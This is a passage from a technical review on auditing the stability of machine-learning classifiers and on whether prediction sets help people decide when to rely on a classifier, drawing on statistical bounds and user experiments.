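where $\kappa$ is roughly the number of separate training sets of size $n$ that the auditor's data could fill. If she has only as many records as the bank trains on, $\kappa = 1$. Even for a perfectly stable algorithm, her power is then at most $0.05/0.95$, or 5.3%, which is hardly better than certifying at random.

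A program with a hidden rule shows why. If any training record has an income of exactly $48,217.63, the program approves everyone when the number of records is even and rejects everyone when it is odd. Deleting any other record then reverses every decision. If one applicant in 19,400 has this income, just over 5% of training sets of 1,000 contain such a record, so the program is too unstable to certify.

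However, the auditor's own 1,000 records contain no such applicant about 95% of the time. The program then behaves just like one without the rule unless she tries that exact income, and incomes can take so many values that there is always one she is very unlikely to try. So if her test certifies the harmless program with probability $p$, it certifies the program with the hidden rule with probability at least about $0.95p$. A valid test can't certify the program with the hidden rule more than 5% of the time, so $p$ can't exceed about 5.3%.

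Kim and Barber also show that the auditor gains little from reading the finished models or knowing that they are all linear. The rule is in the training program, and a finished model may show no trace of it.

Real banks presumably don't write such rules, and an auditor who assumes this could accept weaker evidence. But her certificate would depend on an assumption about a program she can't inspect. An ordinary program could also be unstable on rare data, for instance if it switches to a less stable fitting method when the data contain an unusual code for a missing value.

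### Limited computation and fewer possible values

Kim and Barber let the auditor train as many models as she likes, and their proof needs data with infinitely many possible values. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, remove both idealizations. They give the auditor a budget $B$, which is the total number of training examples she can feed to the algorithm over all her runs. Her power is at most

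$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta}\right)^{B/n}.$$

If she can do only one full-size training run, this is again 5.3% in the example, however much data she has. An algorithm can fail for 5% of random seeds, and a single run will usually miss those seeds.

A second bound applies when the features have a limited number of possible combinations, $|\mathcal X|$. If the auditor has $N$ examples in all, with or without labels, and $B$ is less than $|\mathcal X|$, her power is at most

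$$\frac{\alpha}{1-B/|\mathcal X|}\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta-1/n}\right)^{N/n}.$$

This covers classifiers with only two labels. Suppose each record consists of 30 yes-or-no answers, which gives about a billion combinations. An auditor who has 1,000 records and trains 500 models on 1,000 records each uses 500,000 training records in total. That is a tiny fraction of a billion, so her power is still at most 5.3%. With ten questions there are only 1,024 combinations. She can try them all, so she cannot miss a rare record, and this bound no longer limits her power. Luo and Barber conclude that when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only method that can certify stability for every algorithm.

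### A question the auditor can answer

The auditor's task is much easier if she asks about one model, one input and the training set the bank used. The input's instability is the share of single-record deletions that change the model's prediction for it. To estimate this, she can pick records at random, retrain without each one using the same seed, and count how often the prediction changes. She needs no assumptions about the algorithm or the population, because she is sampling from a finite list.

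The hidden rule does not prevent verification here. If the bank's data include someone with the special income, almost any deletion reveals the rule. Otherwise, the rule has no effect on this model or any of its leave-one-out models, though it may take effect next year, when the bank retrains on new records.

Suppose she tries 500 deletions and the answer never changes. If the true instability were $p$, this would happen with probability of about $(1-p)^{500}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

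$$p = 1-0.05^{1/500}\approx 0.006 .$$

So her evidence is consistent with an instability of up to about 0.6%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of deletions.

| Deletions sampled | Changed answers | 95% upper limit on instability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 5 | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit is higher for a claim about many inputs at once. Soloff and colleagues tested 10,000 clothing images. An outsider who wants to be 95% confident about all of them can allow each image a 0.0005% chance of error, which raises the limit from 0.6% to 2.4%.

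The highest measured instability among many inputs also tends to overstate the true maximum. Suppose each of the 1,726 test cases in the cause-of-death study had a true instability of 1%. If someone tested each case with its own random sample of 500 deletions, the highest measured instability would typically be between 2.5% and 3%.

In a large training set, deleting records at random will probably miss a single record whose removal would reverse a decision, though influence estimates can help identify which records to try removing.

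The distinction between a model and the algorithm that produced it also applies to accuracy. Cases kept out of training show how accurate the bank's current model is, but not how accurate the algorithm would be on other training sets. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) consider a case where two labels are equally common and the tester has only one more data point than the algorithm trains on. Even if the algorithm is perfect, no valid black-box test has more than about a $2\alpha$ chance of confirming that it beats guessing. Assuming that the algorithm is stable doesn't remove this limit, unless it is so stable that its models all have nearly the same error.

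### Looking inside the program

These limits don't apply to an auditor who can analyze the training procedure. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, calculate a range for each of a network's parameters that contains every value training could have produced if someone had replaced up to a given number of examples. They then calculate the lowest and highest loss any network within those ranges could have on a given case. The difference is an upper bound on how much replacing those examples could change the loss.

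Such a limit can sometimes rule out a changed label. Suppose a network choosing between two labels gives "approve" a probability of 0.8, so the cross-entropy loss for that label is 0.22. The decision changes only if this loss rises above 0.69. If no single replacement can raise it by more than 0.4, none can reverse the decision. This holds even for replacements nobody tried, but only for the observed dataset and a fixed seed.

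The calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, and they widen further with deeper networks and longer training, sometimes until they are useless. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker got informative results for small networks and for classifiers trained on top of existing language models, such as Gemma-4-E2B. Their main aim was to bound the average gap between training error and true error, not to certify individual labels.

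A guarantee by construction, such as the one from subbagging and the inflated argmax, requires less analysis. The auditor only has to check that the developer averaged enough models in the specified way and applied the right rule to the average. The auditor doesn't need to know how the training algorithm works, and the guarantee holds even if that algorithm contains a hidden rule. Barber and Samworth's general framework for such guarantees covers any method of averaging and any kind of change to the data.

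The bank needs this kind of guarantee, or an analysis of its program, if it claims that its classifier will stay stable on data it hasn't collected yet or for every possible applicant. It also needs one if someone might choose the data maliciously. For a dispute about one decision by the current model, a few hundred random deletions may be enough, unless the complaint is that the decision depended on one particular person.

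### What a published figure should include

A stability figure means little without the details of the test. A developer who publishes one should report:

- **The model and data.** A result for one trained model doesn't carry over to the next version.
- **The change and the sample size.** "No changes in 500 random single deletions" is informative, while "0% instability" hides the upper limit of 0.6%.
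- **The randomness.** The developer should say whether the seed was fixed, and how often answers change when nothing is deleted. For an ensemble, the developer should also report how the subsamples were drawn. When testing single deletions, Edelhertz and colleagues drew theirs from a shared pool, which reduces the noise from sampling.
- **The inputs and the score.** The developer should say whether the figure is an average or a maximum over test cases. If the classifier returns sets, readers also need the average set size and the score used to compare sets.

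## Do sets of labels help people decide when to rely on a classifier?

In experiments, people who saw sets of labels usually made more accurate decisions than people working alone, but not always more accurate than people who saw only the classifier's best guess. It is less clear whether the sets helped people tell good advice from bad.

### What counts as appropriate reliance?

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance".

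*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes that in a task with two possible answers and fixed advice, the share of decisions that show appropriate reliance equals the joint accuracy of the person and the system. But this total doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 loan applicants. One loan officer always follows it, so he is right 80 times. A second officer overrides it in 15 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, but also in 15 of the 80 where it is right, so she is right 80 times too. If the bank buys a classifier that is right 90 times, the first officer's accuracy rises to 90%, but he is no better at judging when to rely on it.

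People who agree with advice may not have relied on it, since they may have reached the same answer alone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore looks at whether people switch when the advice differs from their initial decision.

Sets of labels complicate the definition. A person can choose from a set that contains the true label and still pick the wrong one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a conformal set isn't fully defined. For example, the set {cat, dog} doesn't show which label is more likely.

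### Do sets make people more accurate?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions, with 50 people in each combination. For each task, people had no help, saw the classifier's three most probable labels, or saw a conformal set. The researchers calibrated the conformal sets to contain the true label about as often as the top three labels did.

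The last three columns of the table give effect sizes. Each is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation of individual people's accuracy.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Average conformal set | Top three vs. no help | Conformal vs. no help | Conformal vs. top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs, 20 labels | 83% | 1.68 labels | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
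| Emotions in online comments, 10 labels | 67% | 2.49 labels | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of names in sentences, 20 labels | 91% | 1.82 labels | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All of these differences except the 0.3 were statistically significant. In the emotion task, people given conformal sets were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for people given the top three labels.

Since the two kinds of list had similar coverage, Cresswell and colleagues attribute the conformal sets' advantage to their smaller average size and to the way their size indicated the classifier's uncertainty. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. A less efficient method raised the average set in the emotion task to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell to 57% because fewer sets had only one label. A better image classifier also helped people with conformal sets much more than people with the top three labels, so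 current classifiers might make conformal sets more useful than they were in 2024.

However, the classifier alone was more accurate than the people it was helping in two of the three tasks. In the emotion task, its top label was right 67% of the time. Participants who saw several labels couldn't copy the top one, because the researchers hid the order and the probabilities.

People with conformal sets chose a label from the set 92% of the time in the emotion task, which matched the sets' coverage. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying set sizes may better convey when to trust a set. But the match doesn't show that people went outside the set when it was wrong. If they had chosen a label outside the set at random 8% of the time, they would have rejected a correct set in 7.4% of all cases and a wrong one in only 0.6%. The on-screen instructions may not have helped, because they gave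 a 92% probability that the answer was in the set. Coverage is an average over inputs, and the probability for any particular comment could be higher or lower.

### Small sets, large sets and unfamiliar images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found a less consistent benefit. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants saw either no predictions, the top label with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set without probabilities. All of them could search for any other label.

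Four of each person's images resembled the classifier's training data, and the researchers corrupted the other 12 with effects such as blur, snow or frost. They called an image easy or hard according to how well the classifier did on it. The table shows people's estimated accuracy.

| Images | Average conformal set | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, smaller sets | 8 labels | 56% | 65% | 74% |
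| Corrupted, easy | 17 labels | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30 labels | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 91 labels | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On hard familiar images, where conformal sets averaged 51 labels, people shown the sets were right only 53% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that long lists take too much effort to read. When people got one of these images wrong, their set still contained the true label about 60% of the time.

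On the hard corrupted images with smaller sets, the top label was always wrong. People who saw it were right 17% of the time, compared with 24% for people with no help, which is a fairly direct measurement of the harm from over-reliance. People who saw conformal sets were right nearly twice as often as those with no help. But where the sets averaged 91 labels, people with no help did just as well (52%).

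Differences in design explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Cresswell and colleagues used 10 or 20 possible labels, so their sets were short, and they compared lists that had the same coverage and showed no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many images with long sets, and only their top-label and top-ten displays showed probabilities. For the easy images, the top label was always correct, so a set could only add wrong alternatives. For the hard corrupted images, the top ten contained the true label 60% of the time when the conformal sets were smaller and 20% of the time when they were larger, while the conformal sets contained it 90% of the time in both cases. Part of the conformal sets' advantage on these images came from including the true label more often.

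That 90% coverage was not guaranteed, because corrupted images aren't exchangeable with the ordinary ones used for calibration. If the sets had left out the correct label more often, they might have misled people as badly as the wrong top labels did.

### Should people be free to leave the set?

A system can prevent people from wrongly overriding a set of labels by requiring them to choose from it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected about 194,000 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The strict version of their system made people choose from the conformal set, while the lenient version added an "Other" option that let them pick any category. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive setting.

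With the lenient version, people rarely found the true label when the set missed it. There were more cases in which the set contained the true label and the person still got it wrong. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm of letting people choose outside the set, because some of the errors were wrong choices within the set, which a restriction wouldn't prevent.

The strict version doesn't teach people when to rely on the classifier, because the classifier makes the decision whenever a set has only one label. In this experiment, the classifier was right 85% of the time and people alone were right 76% of the time, so letting it make some decisions could raise accuracy even if nobody's judgment improved.

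Restricting people to the labels in a set would work badly when the classifier is often wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the top label was correct for only 40% of the hard familiar images with smaller sets, but people who saw it got 56% right because they could reject it. Restriction can also force an error on someone who would have been right alone. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a way to keep the rate of such errors below a chosen limit, but found a trade-off between avoiding them and improving accuracy.

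A later experiment tested limiting people's options over a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about controlling a wildfire. When an AI agent limited their options at each step, players scored about 30% higher than players on their own and just over 2% higher than the agent alone. The small margin over the agent suggests that most of the improvement came from the agent, though the players did add something.

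This system chose its options with a rule similar to the fixed-margin rule for stable classifiers. It allowed every action whose score, after a small random bonus, came within a chosen margin of the best action's score. But the researchers chose the margin to improve the players' results. They didn't retrain the agent or check whether its options would stay consistent after retraining.

### What if another model would have disagreed?

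A person who makes the final decision might cancel out arbitrary differences between models. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers trained one model on a single year of past applications and another on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

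When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1), which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The interval includes an effect of one point, which would matter to these applicants because only about 4% of them were admitted. A small effect also doesn't show that officers relied on the scores appropriately, since officers who ignored them completely would produce the same result. Officers saw only one score for each applicant, so the experiment can't show how they would have responded to seeing the models disagree.

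*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* examined whether learning that models disagree changes how fair people think a use of AI is. Each of its 358 American participants considered one use, such as detecting tumors, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline seats. They rated its fairness, then rated it again after learning that a second model agreed with human experts just as often as the first but sometimes contradicted it.

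Their overall ratings didn't change significantly. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that the system would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points, while average agreement that using it was appropriate rose by 0.13. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

People had much stronger views about what should happen when the models disagree. When they chose between two remedies, they picked "let a human expert decide" 80% of the time it was offered and a random outcome 28% of the time it was offered. They preferred an expert more strongly in high-stakes cases. A classifier that returns "approve or reject" and passes the case to a loan officer comes close to what they wanted, if a loan officer is available.

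The survey doesn't show how the car-loan applicant would feel. No participant learned that a different model would have changed their own outcome, and the researchers expect that learning this would lower fairness ratings. The question was also about two equally good models, and people might react differently to a decision that depended on one stranger's record.

### How to test stable sets

None of these experiments used sets built for stability. The results for conformal sets may not apply to stable sets, which can be much smaller and have no coverage guarantee. Someone who labeled 50 of the Fashion-MNIST clothing images would see only about one stable set with more than one label, so an ordinary experiment could hardly detect any benefit.

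The cause-of-death data would make a better test. With subbagged gradient boosting, a doctor reading 50 interviews would see about eight stable sets with more than one cause. Researchers could record each doctor's own diagnosis first, then randomly show one of four kinds of advice from the same subbagged model:

- the most probable cause alone
- the most probable cause with all the probabilities
- the inflated argmax set
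- a conformal set, with the same average size as the inflated argmax sets

Showing the probabilities matters because they already reveal a near-tie, so a set might add nothing.

For each interview, the researchers would also randomly show advice from either the original model or one retrained with one training example removed, much as the admissions experiment did with its two models. They could then measure how often the retraining changed the doctors' final diagnoses. Random deletions changed the subbagged model's top label only about 0.3% of the time, so the researchers would need to add cases where the label is known to change. If doctors already rely less on the model in close cases, the stable sets may make little difference to their decisions.

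The experiment should measure over-reliance separately, because people may mistake stability for accuracy. Agreement is good evidence of accuracy when advisers make independent mistakes. In a model of independent advisers from *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), two advisers that are each right 90% of the time disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions, and less disagreement implies higher accuracy. Models that differ by one training example share most of their mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. A doctor told only that a set of labels is stable might accept it even when it omits the true cause of death, as the stable sets in the cause-of-death study often did.
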